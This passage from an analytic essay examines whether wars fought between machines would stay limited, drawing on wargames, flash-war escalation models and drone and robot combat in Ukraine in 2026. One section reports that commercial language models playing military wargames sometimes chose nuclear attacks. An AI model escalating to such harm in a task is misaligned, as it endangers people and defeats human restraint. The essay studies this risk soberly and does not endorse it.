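The losses from refusing could also grow over time. The northern government's refusal was worth 17 because it lost only 3 by fighting on. If southern machines could destroy property worth 3 every month, and the northern state needed a year to rebuild, it would lose 36 by refusing, for a 20% chance of a prize worth 100. It would do better to sign unless it could rebuild in less than seven months. Southern machines might keep inflicting such losses by blocking steel exports or wrecking empty warehouses while letting food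 and medicine through. Gartzke agrees that a society which lost its industry and information systems would suffer badly, even if nobody died in the attacks.

People have overestimated this kind of pressure before. The nineteenth-century British politician Richard Cobden, whom Gartzke quotes, thought a war between great nations would use up material and destroy property so fast that it would soon bring them "to reason". The world wars proved him wrong, though the governments in them were fighting for much more than a province.

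Gartzke also answers the argument from cost. Governments can estimate the price of each other's machines fairly well, so they can allow for the expected losses when they bargain and reach a deal without fighting. If they fight anyway, they probably disagree about something they can't infer from the price of a vehicle, such as how much each side wants the land or how many casualties it would accept. Destroying more vehicles will do little to settle that disagreement.

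Escalation is least likely when the stakes are small. Suppose each state again puts its chances at 60% and a machine war costs each of them 3, but they are fighting over an uninhabited island worth 20. Their claims total 24, which is 4 more than the island is worth, while their combined costs are 6, so there is room for a deal even before the battle. With the same odds and costs, this is true of any prize worth less than 30. A state that lost a machine battle for the island would also have little reason to send bombers, because retaliation would do it more harm than the island was worth. Gartzke expects losers to make modest concessions when they don't care much about the stakes.

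Two states might try to lower the stakes of each battle by dividing the province into twenty districts and letting their machines fight for one at a time. This could work for pastures, where winning one doesn't help a side win the next. It would fail at the rail junction, because whoever held it could move batteries and ammunition to every later battle. The northern government would have almost as much reason to bomb southern cities over the junction as over the whole province.

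## Whether losing machines instead of people slows or speeds escalation

When the northern government considers bombing southern cities over the rail junction, it may have lost hundreds of machines and not one citizen. Some researchers would expect that to restrain it, because leaders retaliate less for a wrecked machine than for a dead crew. Others expect the machines to react to each other so fast that a small clash becomes a large one before anybody can stop it. Both could be right, since leaders may be less inclined to retaliate for lost machines, but the fighting may escalate before they can decide how to respond.

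### Seven teams and one lost aircraft

The best evidence for restraint comes from wargames run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, in which people with relevant experience decide how to respond to an invented crisis. *Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) describes sessions at Harvard University and MIT Lincoln Labs in autumn 2017, for which he randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. His scenario resembles the border province. Dakastan, a fictional American ally in Central Asia, disputes a resource-rich border region with its neighbour Katunia. Katunian forces shoot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft with a missile in Dakastan's airspace, and most of the wreckage lands in Katunia. Each team played the same group of planners at an American air operations centre and had half an hour to recommend a response.

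*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) describes a wargame in which seven teams decided how to respond to the loss of an aircraft. Four teams learned that it was a Predator drone, and none of them recommended military strikes. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that the four Americans on board were dead, and all three recommended strikes.

One drone team moved later flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another threatened sanctions, planned fighter escorts for future drones and warned that it would use force next time. Of the three teams that had lost a crew, two planned to strike Katunian military facilities, and the third planned to attack any forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies. Two of the three sent troops into Katunia to bring the dead home.

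This split is unlikely to be luck. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they had lost, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed group only one time in 35. But that calculation doesn't show how other officers would act in a different crisis, and Lin-Greenberg considers seven games too few for statistical conclusions. He relies more on what the players said to each other. The drone teams joked about the empty cockpit, and one agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." The drone teams also worried about looking weak more than he had expected. The crewed teams spoke more angrily but still tried to avoid a wider war. One chose to hit a single missile site, overruling a member who wanted to hit a whole company of them.

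An MC-12 costs $17 million and a Predator just over $4 million, but the difference in price doesn't seem to have influenced how the teams reacted. The teams that lost the MC-12 talked about its crew and never mentioned its price.

Lin-Greenberg found a similar pattern in a larger survey, which put a comparable story to 158 American military officers. Some read about a drone, and others about a crewed aircraft whose pilot was killed, captured or rescued. Each officer chose one of five responses: no action, a diplomatic protest, sanctions, a show of force, or a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses for the drone, even compared with the cases in which the pilot survived. Officers therefore seem to treat an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious in itself, whether or not anyone dies. If so, Canning's "mission kill", the shot that disables a tank's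 gun and spares its crew, might still provoke the northern government more than the destruction of an empty vehicle would.

The games followed a script and had no opposing team, so Katunia never responded to the players' moves. The players were military planners, and elected leaders may worry more about public opinion. The players also lost only one aircraft. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated attacks on drones to bring stronger responses, particularly if the losses seriously weaken a state's ability to conduct military operations. He thinks states with small fleets would reach that point sooner.

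Restraint after losing machines may also encourage rivals to attack them more often. In another of his wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's aircraft when it was a drone. Suppose that losing a crewed aircraft has a 40% chance of leading to strikes and losing a drone has a 5% chance. If a rival shoots down ten drones because it expects restraint, the chance that at least one of those losses leads to strikes is also about 40%. This assumes that each loss is independent. If anger or damage builds up, fewer than ten losses would carry the same risk.

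### Lost aircraft outside the laboratory

Russia's behaviour in 2015 fits the games well. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Moscow denied losing any aircraft and did not visibly retaliate. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and a pilot died. *Remote Controlled Restraint* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) recounts that Russian forces bombarded Turkish-backed rebels in Syria and struck a Turkish supply convoy. Russia also sent warships with long-range air defences to the Mediterranean, imposed sanctions and moved to stop its tourists from visiting Turkey.

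This comparison is less controlled than the one in the wargames. The jet was the second aircraft Turkey had shot down in two months, so Russia may have been reacting to both losses, not just the second. Moscow could also pretend that the drone was not Russian, which is much harder to do with a dead pilot. That deniability helps explain why leaders can ignore the loss of a drone, but the northern government could hardly deny having lost an army.

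In 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million. President Trump said it made "a big, big difference" that nobody had been in it, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of bombs. Gartzke argued that a state could show resolve by sacrificing machines it valued highly enough. The 2019 case suggests that those machines would have to be very expensive, at least for a country as rich as the United States.

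During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and China shot down dozens of American military aircraft, with and without crews, outside combat zones. According to Lin-Greenberg, Washington generally refused to acknowledge a lost drone, even when its rivals paraded the wreckage through their capitals. After North Korea shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 Americans, the United States mobilised forces on a large scale. But most losses of crewed aircraft led to nothing worse than strongly worded diplomatic messages. The death of a crew makes a harsh response more likely, but governments often hold back even then.

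All of these were single losses between states that were not openly at war, and officials had hours or days to decide what to do. They are good evidence that people forgive the loss of a machine more easily than the loss of a crew, but they don't show what machines would do to each other while officials were still deciding.

### How a false alarm could spread

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), physicist Jürgen Altmann and international relations specialist Frank Sauer explain how a clash could grow without anyone choosing to enlarge it. Both belong to a committee that campaigns for robot arms control. They argue that an autonomous machine can fire at once, while a remotely operated one has to wait for its operator's command. If waiting means losing machines, both armies have a reason to let software decide. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said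 in 2016 that his country would not delegate lethal decisions to machines, but admitted that it might have to reconsider if a competitor did.

Suppose both armies deploy swarms, large groups of drones that coordinate among themselves. The US Defense Department demonstrated one with 103 small drones in October 2016. A southern swarm and a northern one face each other, both under orders to fire only if attacked. A southern drone mistakes sunlight glinting off a northern vehicle for the flame of a rocket. If the rocket were real, the drone would have a fraction of a second to act before it was destroyed, so its software fires. The northern machines detect a real attack and fire back at every southern machine in reach, and southern machines further along the front respond to that.

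Altmann and Sauer argue that neither army could have tested this exchange in advance. The northern engineers know how their own software responds to a southern attack, but they can't run it against the southern software, which is secret.

Paul Scharre, a writer on military technology, calls such an event a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when high-speed trading programs helped to drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. Altmann and Sauer give another example. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other and raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million before one of the sellers intervened.

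Simple arithmetic shows why speed matters so much. Suppose each attack provokes an average of *R* attacks in reply. If *R* is below 1, the exchange dies out. At 0.8, for example, one mistaken shot leads to about five attacks in all. If *R* is above 1, each wave of attacks is larger than the last until the machines run out or somebody stops the exchange. The figures below are invented and count every attack in the first minute after the mistake.

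| Replies to each attack (*R*) | Time between waves | Attacks in the first minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 30 seconds | 2 |
| 1.2 | 4 seconds | about 70 |
| 1.2 | 2 seconds | about 1,180 |
| 0.9 | 2 seconds | about 10 |

If an operator must approve each reply and takes 30 seconds to do so, the armies have exchanged two shots after a minute, and somebody may have noticed that the first was a mistake. If software replies every two seconds, most of both armies could be gone by then. The average number of replies each shot provokes is just as important, because the fighting tends to grow if it is 1.2 and die out if it is 0.9, but an engineer could not easily measure it before the battle.

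People have caught false alarms before. During the Cold War, both superpowers received mistaken warnings of nuclear attack, from causes as trivial as sunlight on clouds and a training tape in the wrong computer. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported a malfunction instead of the American missiles that his screen showed. Officers like him had time to check, because a missile took ten to thirty minutes to arrive and a bomber took hours. Stock exchanges have automatic "circuit breakers" that suspend trading when prices move too fast, but Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no equivalent. Two states at war have no authority above them that can impose a pause on both, as an exchange can on its traders.

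The comparison with share trading is limited because a sell order is only a signal, while a drone has to fly to its target and a gun vehicle has to reload. Two-second waves are therefore plausible only where the machines are already loaded and close together. Altmann and Sauer's argument also requires this closeness, and they accept that the danger mostly disappears when only one side has autonomous weapons.

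Governments might also foresee the danger. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which is mainly about nuclear weapons, argues that armed forces want systems that work and that leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. It also describes pressure in the other direction, because a government that fears losing a fast conventional war may prepare to use its nuclear weapons sooner, and people deciding quickly tend to rely on snap judgements. The article concludes that there is too little evidence to settle the matter. Harvard's Belfer Center expects senior American officials to limit the use of fully autonomous weapons against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, partly because of the risk of escalation. A blockade may leave time for such caution, but two robot armies already fighting over a rail junction would have less time, and either would lose machines if it were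 slower than the other.

We can't tell from Lin-Greenberg's results whether a flash war would happen, because his players had thirty minutes to think about the loss of one remotely piloted drone. In a flash war, people would face a large loss with no time to consider it.

### Robots at sea, then a crewed submarine

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame that comes closer to the thought experiment, because both sides had autonomous systems and could respond to each other. In the scenario, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to counterbalance China, the dominant power in its region. The designers wanted to know whether a crisis with decisions at machine speed would also escalate at machine speed. Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, recalled in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team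 had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring or even noticing.

For a while, the game went roughly that way. According to a summary by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, the United States launched a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the AI system that advised its commanders. The attack had little effect because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend on the system. American and Japanese ships held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their missile defences fully autonomous, and China only watched. Then, on its AI's advice, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could not see the point, and the blockade failed.

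China then turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When American and Japanese forces began hunting its submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. Nobody had died yet, but the American and Japanese players decided China had gone too far and sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China responded with a full-scale missile attack that caused casualties and drove the American and Japanese fleets out of range, then declared victory. The American side would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued.

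Wong said that the first human deaths "really raised the temperature" and that it was a different game afterwards. That supports the idea that people react far more strongly to losing people than to losing machines. But the earlier machine losses did not keep the conflict contained. The Chinese players may have seen the cargo ship and the aircraft as low-risk targets because nobody was on board. The other side tolerated those losses for a time, then chose to kill a crew. Lin-Greenberg had expected something like this after repeated attacks, and in RAND's game it happened after only a few.

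RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation in the game. In the Foundation's account of the moves, though, misunderstanding mattered at least as much. The American players did not know what the one-ship blockade meant, and people decided to sink the submarine. So the game is better evidence that machines can confuse the people who face them than that a war can escalate out of control within seconds.

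The players also switched their machines to more autonomous settings to signal resolve. RAND thought machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm things down. If the northern army pulled its vehicles back a kilometre as a peace gesture, southern software might classify the move as regrouping before an attack, or as a chance for the south to attack.

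RAND distinguished between who makes the decisions and who is in the line of fire. As the Sasakawa Peace Foundation explains it, escalation is less likely, and mistakes do less damage, when people decide and mostly machines are exposed, as on the American and Japanese side. Escalation is much more likely on a side like China's, where machines decide and mostly people are exposed. In the border war, machines would both make the decisions and take the losses. Mistakes would be more likely because the machines would decide quickly, but each would be easier to forgive because the vehicles would be empty. RAND's game does not show which effect would be stronger.

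It was also only one game. An article in War on the Rocks argues that analysts who want more than anecdotes should play the same game many times while controlling what changes between runs. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, came closer to that in early 2023, when it ran crisis simulations as a randomised trial. The players were uncertain how far a rival great power had built AI into its forces. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that different levels of AI had no observable effect on strategy, and that players generally tried to combine several instruments of power.

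This is useful evidence against the idea that a rival's AI frightens leaders into recklessness. It barely tests Altmann and Sauer's argument, because people still chose the moves and no swarms exchanged fire while they decided.

### When a language model plays the general

Researchers have also let AI models make the decisions. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera of the Georgia Institute of Technology and colleagues tested commercial language models in the kind of wargame people use to compare military and diplomatic strategies. Some of the games ended in nuclear attacks, Discover magazine reported. Those models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current model would escalate.

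The way researchers set up a game also affects the results. A model may recommend more or less aggressive action depending on whether it has to write out a discussion among the players before stating what they would do. Another article in War on the Rocks argues that wargames are valuable because of the people in them, whose choices reflect their careers, institutions and tolerance for risk. A model playing an American colonel has never lost a colleague, though it may have written many times about abandoning restraint.

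Such games are therefore poor substitutes for Lin-Greenberg's, which were about human anger and caution. They are relevant if a government lets a model advise it or choose its moves, as China's players did in RAND's game. Even then, they don't test the software that could start a flash war, which decides in half a second whether a glint is a rocket, without first reasoning about national strategy. A northern cabinet with a cautious AI adviser could still find that its drones had started a battle before the adviser could respond.

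### What the no-harm rule would change

Suppose the mistaken shot at dawn happens between armies that both follow the no-harm rule. In a field with no people in it, the rule permits every shot that follows, so it would not stop the exchange from growing, though no one would be hurt.

The rule would help more where people are present. If checking for them lengthens the time between waves from two seconds to four, the first minute contains about 70 attacks instead of 1,180, although the total would still reach 1,180 a minute later. The rule also forbids replies that would endanger somebody. If one reply in four is forbidden, *R* falls from 1.2 to 0.9, and the exchange ends after about ten attacks. The soldiers sitting on northern gun vehicles, who could halt a deliberate attack, might therefore stop an accidental one too, at least on the ground.

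The greater danger comes afterwards, when the northern government learns that it has lost most of its army in three minutes. Nobody is dead, so on Lin-Greenberg's evidence its ministers should be less angry than if they had lost soldiers. But his players who had lost a crew wanted to strike partly to prevent further attacks, not only out of anger. The northern government has the same motive even though nobody died, because it can't stop the next southern advance with machines. It may therefore decide to drop the rule and send its infantry and bombers.

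The ministers would also have to guess whether the southern attack was an accident. Altmann and Sauer argue that cheap swarms are hard to defend against and risk no soldiers, which gives each side a strong incentive to attack first. A surprise attack would look much like a malfunction, at least for the first few hours. The southern government could prove the attack was an accident by handing over its machines' records, but these would also reveal secrets that would help the northern army in the next battle.

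Attacks that hurt nobody can still be dangerous. Altmann and Sauer warn that swarms could attack the antennas and sensors that a state uses to control its nuclear weapons or to detect an attack. If the northern state had nuclear weapons, a southern drone could wreck an unstaffed warning radar without breaking the no-harm rule, unless the drone's designers had made it count the risk of a nuclear response as a foreseeable harm. The northern government might take the loss of that radar as the opening of a nuclear attack. Lin-Greenberg's finding about a cheap reconnaissance drone would offer little reassurance here, because the government would be alarmed at losing part of its warning system.

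Scharre doubts that machine losses alone would persuade a government to stop. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he asked how anyone could end a war fought at superhuman speed, and said that people would probably have to suffer and die before wars ended. If he is right, a flash war might end in minutes, but the dispute behind it might continue and cause human casualties.

A state could try to stop the exchange with something like the stock market's circuit breakers, which the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has suggested for military AI. In the example with two-second waves and 1.2 replies to each attack, southern engineers might program their machines to stop firing once the two sides had made a combined 20 attacks, until a person authorised them to continue. The limit would take effect after about 16 seconds.

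This could work even if the northern army had no such limit. Its machines fire only when attacked, so they would soon have no attacks to answer. Expert players in a tabletop game by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution reached a similar view about collisions between American and Chinese drones. According to Breaking Defense, they thought safety rules for uncrewed craft were worth adopting even if China refused to do so.

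But a deliberate attacker could fire unopposed on an army that had stopped to ask for permission. If the attack is real and the southern officer on duty needs a minute to decide, he may lose much of his force in that minute. A higher limit would reduce that risk but let an accidental exchange go further. With a limit of 20, each side would have lost about ten machines when the shooting stopped, and the northern ministers would be considering a loss much closer to the single drone that Lin-Greenberg's players were willing to accept losing.

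## What machine combat in Ukraine shows

The war in Ukraine is the closest real case to the imagined war over the border province. Russia and Ukraine destroy thousands of each other's machines every month, but neither follows the target-only, no-harm or protection rule, and both also use machines to kill people. So the war can't show whether people would be reliable shields against constrained machines, or whether a government that had lost only machines would accept defeat. It can show which targets armies choose when none of these rules limits them. Most figures come from the two armies or from manufacturers, who have reasons to exaggerate.

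### Interceptors against attack drones

The largest contest between machines is in the air. Since 2022, Russia has launched Shaheds, long-range attack drones based on an Iranian design, at Ukrainian cities. Ukraine increasingly counters them with interceptors, small drones that operators steer into the attackers. A typical interceptor costs about $2,300, according to The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026). When the two collide over open country, one machine destroys another and nobody is hurt, much as Canning hoped.

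Interceptors were winning against Russian drones in the spring of 2026. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reported that interceptor flights rose by nearly 55% from February to March and that interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May. Russian launches then fell noticeably.

Russia responded with jet-powered drones that reach between 240 and 500 km/h, compared with less than 200 for an ordinary Shahed. *Ukraine races to counter Russia's jet-powered drone attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on Ukrainian military data, counts about 450 of them in June and 2,850 in August. Mukhina (2026) recalls in *Combat shows speed alone can't catch Russia's jet-powered drones* that eight Ukrainian firms had said the previous winter that their interceptors were ready. But when the army tested a new generation of interceptors in July, many were hard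 to control at such speeds, and some crashed into fields and forests.

Ukraine's defences have since partly recovered. The May figures below come from The Kyiv Independent. The later figures come from Ukraine's General Staff, as reported in UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) and UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*.

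| Period in 2026 | Drones launched | Share stopped | Share of jet-powered drones stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | nearly 7,500 | about 95% at the peak | – |
| October | 6,473 | 75% | 66% |
| 22–28 November | more than 1,900 | about 83% | 77% |

The change is large, though the counts may not cover the same kinds of drone, since the November count includes decoys. If Ukraine had stopped 95% of drones throughout May, about 375 would have got past its defences. In October, its forces failed to shoot down 1,614. In the November week, jet-powered drones made up nearly 60% of launches but almost 80% of the drones that got through.

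These totals overstate combat between machines, because fighter aircraft, missiles, gun crews and jamming also stop drones. Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* (2026) says better use of interceptors very likely explains the autumn recovery, but Ukraine has not disclosed the reason.

Stopping a drone can also hurt people. UNN reports that drone fragments fell on two districts of Kyiv, killing a woman and injuring four other people. An interceptor under the no-harm rule might have to let an attack drone fly over a town if the wreckage was likely to hit someone, even if the drone would probably kill more people. The protection rule would not solve this, because it still bans injuring people.

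### Ground robots against drones

In most reported fights between machines on the ground, aerial drones attack ground robots. On 29 March 2024, a Ukrainian drone destroyed two Russian robots, one with a grenade launcher and one for laying mines. Army Recognition's *First Historical Drone Combat Between Russian Ground Robots and Ukrainian FPV Aerial* (2024) describes this as possibly the first combat between land and air drones.

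Such attacks are now routine. Ukraine's defence ministry claims that its drone units destroyed or disabled 4,073 Russian ground robots between January and 23 November 2026, including 511 in August, the highest monthly figure. Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026) reports that the units film every hit and that specialists at a government defence-technology body check the recordings. This makes the count more reliable than most battlefield claims, although the checkers work for one side in the war.

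Ground robots occasionally defeat drones. In March 2026, the manufacturer DevDroid said one of its armed robots had destroyed two Russian drones lying in wait near a road (Khomenko, United24 Media). Mediafax describes a video in which a Ukrainian robot catches an attacking drone in a net, though the location is unclear.

No fight between two ground robots has yet been confirmed, and the largest reported robot assault did not involve one. Russian channels claim that 28 Ukrainian robots attacked Russian positions near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine, on about 28 October 2026. Eighteen supposedly carried anti-tank grenade launchers, two carried automatic grenade launchers, and eight were to blow themselves up. According to Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026), the Russians say they stopped the attack with aerial drones, and it is uncertain whether infantry took part. The Ukrainian command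 had not confirmed the attack by 6 November, the article says. Фокус's *Без жодного піхотинця* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same claim, adds that Russia also has armed ground robots, but that nobody has confirmed a Russian assault with dozens of them.

### How much people still control

Ukrainian ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, more than four times the 7,511 in January, according to defence ministry figures. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) notes that the vast majority were simple supply runs.

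People steer these robots from a safe distance, according to a BBC report cited in Newsbomb's *Ιστορική πρωτιά* (2026). In November, a Ukrainian regiment claimed to have carried out the first combat mission with a self-driving ground robot. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) describes a journey of nearly 20 kilometres without operator intervention, along a route that soldiers had scanned with a laser beforehand. The software handled navigation and obstacles, which is much easier than deciding what to attack. Both sides' aerial drones are more autonomous, and Noone reports that full autonomy is increasingly common among them. On the ground, even the newest machine-vision systems struggle with the churned-up terrain between the armies.

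On the night of 14 October 2026, many Ukrainian machines lost contact with their operators. A source in the defence ministry said that SpaceX had imposed a speed limit without warning on Starshield, the military version of its Starlink satellite internet. Terminals lost their connection above 160 km/h, and some units reported losing it at 72 km/h. UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense is trying to determine the reason* (2026) lists interceptor flights, longer-range strikes and front-line supply among the operations affected. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026) reports that some units lost drones worth millions of dollars in total before SpaceX lifted the limit a week later.

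Combat between armies that depend this heavily on links between machines and their operators provides little evidence about the flash war that Altmann and Sauer fear, because most of the machines still cannot react until a person does.

### Three encounters between robots and soldiers

In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade claimed that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its aerial drones and explosive-carrying ground robots, with no Ukrainian infantry involved. Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian* (2026) describes a video, released by DevDroid in January 2026, in which three Russians approach an armed robot one by one, take off their gear and lie down beside it. Soha's *Ukraine tung vũ khí đáng sợ*, which relays a Forbes article, says this was apparently the first surrender to a ground robot on video, though not the first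 to happen. In April, President Zelensky announced that machines alone had taken a Russian position and that its defenders had surrendered, but the army declined to give details.

The second case is a robot that reportedly held a position for 45 days. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) places this in the summer of 2025, at an intersection that Russian troops attacked repeatedly. The robot carried a heavy machine gun, and drones overhead found targets for its remote operator. In Al Bayan's *جندي لا ينزف يصد هجمات روسيا منفرداً لمدة 45 يوماً*, Ukrainian commander Mykola Zinkevych says that the robot replaced four to six soldiers and that the Russians never realised what they were fighting. Every two days the robot left for about four hours so that a crew could recharge, repair and rearm it.

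The claim comes from the Ukrainian unit, and the "45 days" include about twenty trips to the workshop. A machine gun with constant drone surveillance could plausibly stop small groups of infantry, but a team of people, drones and a robot held the intersection.

In the third case, the 2026 attack near Dobropillya, operators used machine guns mounted on three aerial drones and two ground robots to kill five Russians who had slipped behind Ukrainian lines and occupied a few small buildings. Noone writes that the Russians never heard the machines and would have expected gunfire from nearby troops to announce any counterattack. A Ukrainian regiment gave a similar account of a robot assault that July, which may be the same attack. According to Antena 3's *Imagini în premieră* (2026), Russian soldiers reported machine-gun fire over the radio but gave no sign of knowing that robots were shooting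 at them. All the ground robots returned to base.

### Whose soldiers the machines protect

Robots keep some Ukrainian soldiers out of danger, and over thousands of missions they must have prevented many deaths. Zelensky said that the 22,000 robot missions in the first three months of 2026 had saved lives more than 22,000 times. That can't be literally true, because most soldiers who carry supplies forward would survive any one trip.

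The Russians near Dobropillya got no such protection. Ukraine attacked with machines instead of its own soldiers, but the machines still targeted people. An army that wants to spare soldiers on both sides needs robots and a rule about what they may target.

Some evidence suggests that machines draw fire away from people. Forsal.pl's *Z-bloger wypunktował dronową elitę Putina* (2026) reports a pro-war blogger's breakdown of strike data published by Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit. Uncrewed systems account for 36.7% of the hits, and soldiers outside shelter for only 6.6%. But another 15.8% were on fortified positions, which may have had soldiers inside, and Forsal.pl warns that Rubicon probably inflates its results.

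Another Russian pro-war channel called these figures "very alarming". It compared them with the Ukrainian drone forces' claim to have hit more than 168,000 targets between June 2025 and January 2026, about 30% of them personnel. The channel wanted Russia to hit more people too, arguing that it is much easier to build a vehicle than to train an infantryman. If that reasoning spreads, cheaper machines will make soldiers more attractive targets, because a side with plenty of robots loses little when the enemy destroys one.

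Destroying machines can also put people back in danger. Ukraine's defence ministry says that losing ground robots forces Russia to use more armoured vehicles and soldiers to carry supplies, which increases Russian casualties. In the border province, southern attacks on driverless trucks might likewise make the northern army send drivers, but the no-harm rule would protect them, unlike drivers in Ukraine, who are targets.

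### Surrendering to a machine that cannot shoot

The three Russians in the January video lay down in front of a machine gun. They had good reason to think that its operator would kill them if they fought or ran. The soldiers who surrendered in July 2025 faced robots carrying explosives. A robot under the no-harm rule could not carry out such a threat, and a bluff would fail because the enemy would know the rule.

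Soldiers who are cold, hungry and cut off may want to surrender even if the robot poses no threat, and a machine that cannot hurt them might be a safer escort than a nervous soldier. A southern robot could therefore still help take prisoners. But it would have to wait for soldiers to decide to surrender, and northern infantry with enough food and ammunition would have no reason to do so.

The no-harm rule would have weakened the robot at the intersection even more. Al Bayan compares it in size to a ride-on lawnmower. The Russians who kept attacking it reportedly thought they were facing a group of soldiers. Had they known it was a robot that could not injure them, a few could have walked up and disabled it. To hold the intersection under the rule, an army would need heavier machines to block the road, or soldiers of its own.

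### A deadlock that depends on killing

Drones have made it very dangerous for either side to advance. The Kyiv Independent describes a "kill zone" near the front where Russian drones have effectively stopped ordinary vehicles from carrying supplies, replacing troops or collecting the wounded. Aktuálně.cz's *Situace se otočila. Rusové nasadili obávanou speciální jednotku a likvidují operátory* cites a Financial Times analysis that attributes 70–80% of all military casualties to drones. Russian soldiers have tried to get past the drones alone or in pairs.

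This looks like the stalemate that some people predict for machines under the no-harm rule, but its cause is almost the opposite. Movement stops in Ukraine because machines shoot at anyone who moves, whereas the fighting stops in the game about mixing people with machines because neither side's machines may shoot when someone is present. A Ukrainian brigade claimed that in December 2025 a Ukrainian robot destroyed a Russian armoured carrier near Kostyantynivka and killed the soldiers riding on it (Army Recognition, 2025). Under the no-harm rule, no machine could have attacked the carrier while those soldiers were on it.

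If both armies in Ukraine adopted the no-harm rule, infantry could walk across the kill zone without fear of drones, and only enemy soldiers could stop them. Crewed vehicles could follow. Machines could still attack supply robots with no one aboard, so they might continue to block deliveries, but an army could protect each robot by giving it a passenger. The rule could therefore make it easier to advance on foot, at least until the two sides' infantry met.

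The deadlock is still not complete. In February 2026, SpaceX and Ukraine cut off the Starlink terminals that Russian forces were using without authorisation. Ukrainian troops then retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week. The Insider's *No connection* (2026) calls this their most successful offensive since the summer of 2023. Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps also claimed to have regained 277 square kilometres near Lyman in an operation that ended in October 2026. These areas are small for a 1,200-kilometre front, but the February offensive suggests that the balance depends heavily on communications and can shift when one side loses them.

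### From machines to the people behind them

The contest between attack drones and interceptors has not settled any of the issues the two governments are fighting over. Ukraine gained the advantage in May, lost it in the summer and regained part of it by November. Russia replaced its losses and changed its drones' engines. Harasym and colleagues report that Russia's drone-assembly complex at Alabuga added 340 hectares of buildings during the year. Ukrainian intelligence estimates that Russia makes about 3,000 jet-powered drones a month.

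The low price of its drones helps explain why losing them has not made Russia give way. Ukraine's General Staff claims that its forces shot down 7,225 of 7,947 Lancet and Molniya drones, which Russia uses near the front, between 29 October and 4 November. Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026) prices a basic Molniya at about $1,500 and a Lancet at up to $68,000. If nearly all were Molniyas, Russia's losses that week came to about $11 million, which is little for a large state at war. The total would be much higher if many were Lancets, but the General Staff did not say how many of each it shot down.

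Gartzke predicted that a side losing with machines would turn to attacking people. The attacks on Ukrainian cities are weak evidence for this, because Russia was already launching Shahed drones at the cities before Ukraine had interceptors to stop the drones. When the interceptors began to work, Russia kept the same targets and built faster drones. An overnight bombardment of Kyiv on 20 August 2026 killed 15 people, and drones killed two more during the day. Ukraine attacks Russian oil refineries and fuel depots every week. According to Digi24's *Misiuni secrete, identități ascunse. Viața secretă a operatorilor ucraineni de drone*, which relays an AFP report, Kyiv regards these attacks as fair retribution for the bombardment of its cities and a way to cut Russia's energy income.

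The hunting of drone operators fits the prediction better. Rubicon looks for Ukrainian operators up to ten kilometres behind the front. One of them, Dmytro, told the Financial Times that operators had become priority targets because pilots, unlike drones, are hard to replace. According to military reports cited in HuffPost's *Ucrania fulmina el peligroso centro secreto ruso de drones* (2026), a Ukrainian brigade once lost 70% of its drone operators to Rubicon in a week.

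Ukraine has likewise concentrated on killing Rubicon's operators since the summer of 2025. The American Institute for the Study of War links this to a marked fall in Russian drone units' effectiveness in early 2026, according to Forsal.pl's *Kryzys dronowej elity Putina* (2026). The institute also blames Rubicon's rapid expansion, which lowered the quality of its training. In late November, Ukrainian forces struck a Rubicon base in Berdiansk, 107 kilometres behind the front, and said they had destroyed a school for drone pilots. The Kyiv Independent could not verify preliminary reports of more than 30 dead and up to 70 injured (*'Over 30 killed'*).

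Trained people were harder to replace than machines, which gave both armies reason to hunt operators whether or not they were losing. More autonomy would reduce the number of operators near the front, but armies would still need engineers, mechanics and mission planners, who would be just as hard to replace. The no-harm rule would stop southern machines from attacking these people in the border province, but a southern pilot could still bomb the building where they worked.

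## Whether both sides could adopt the rule and trust each other to keep it

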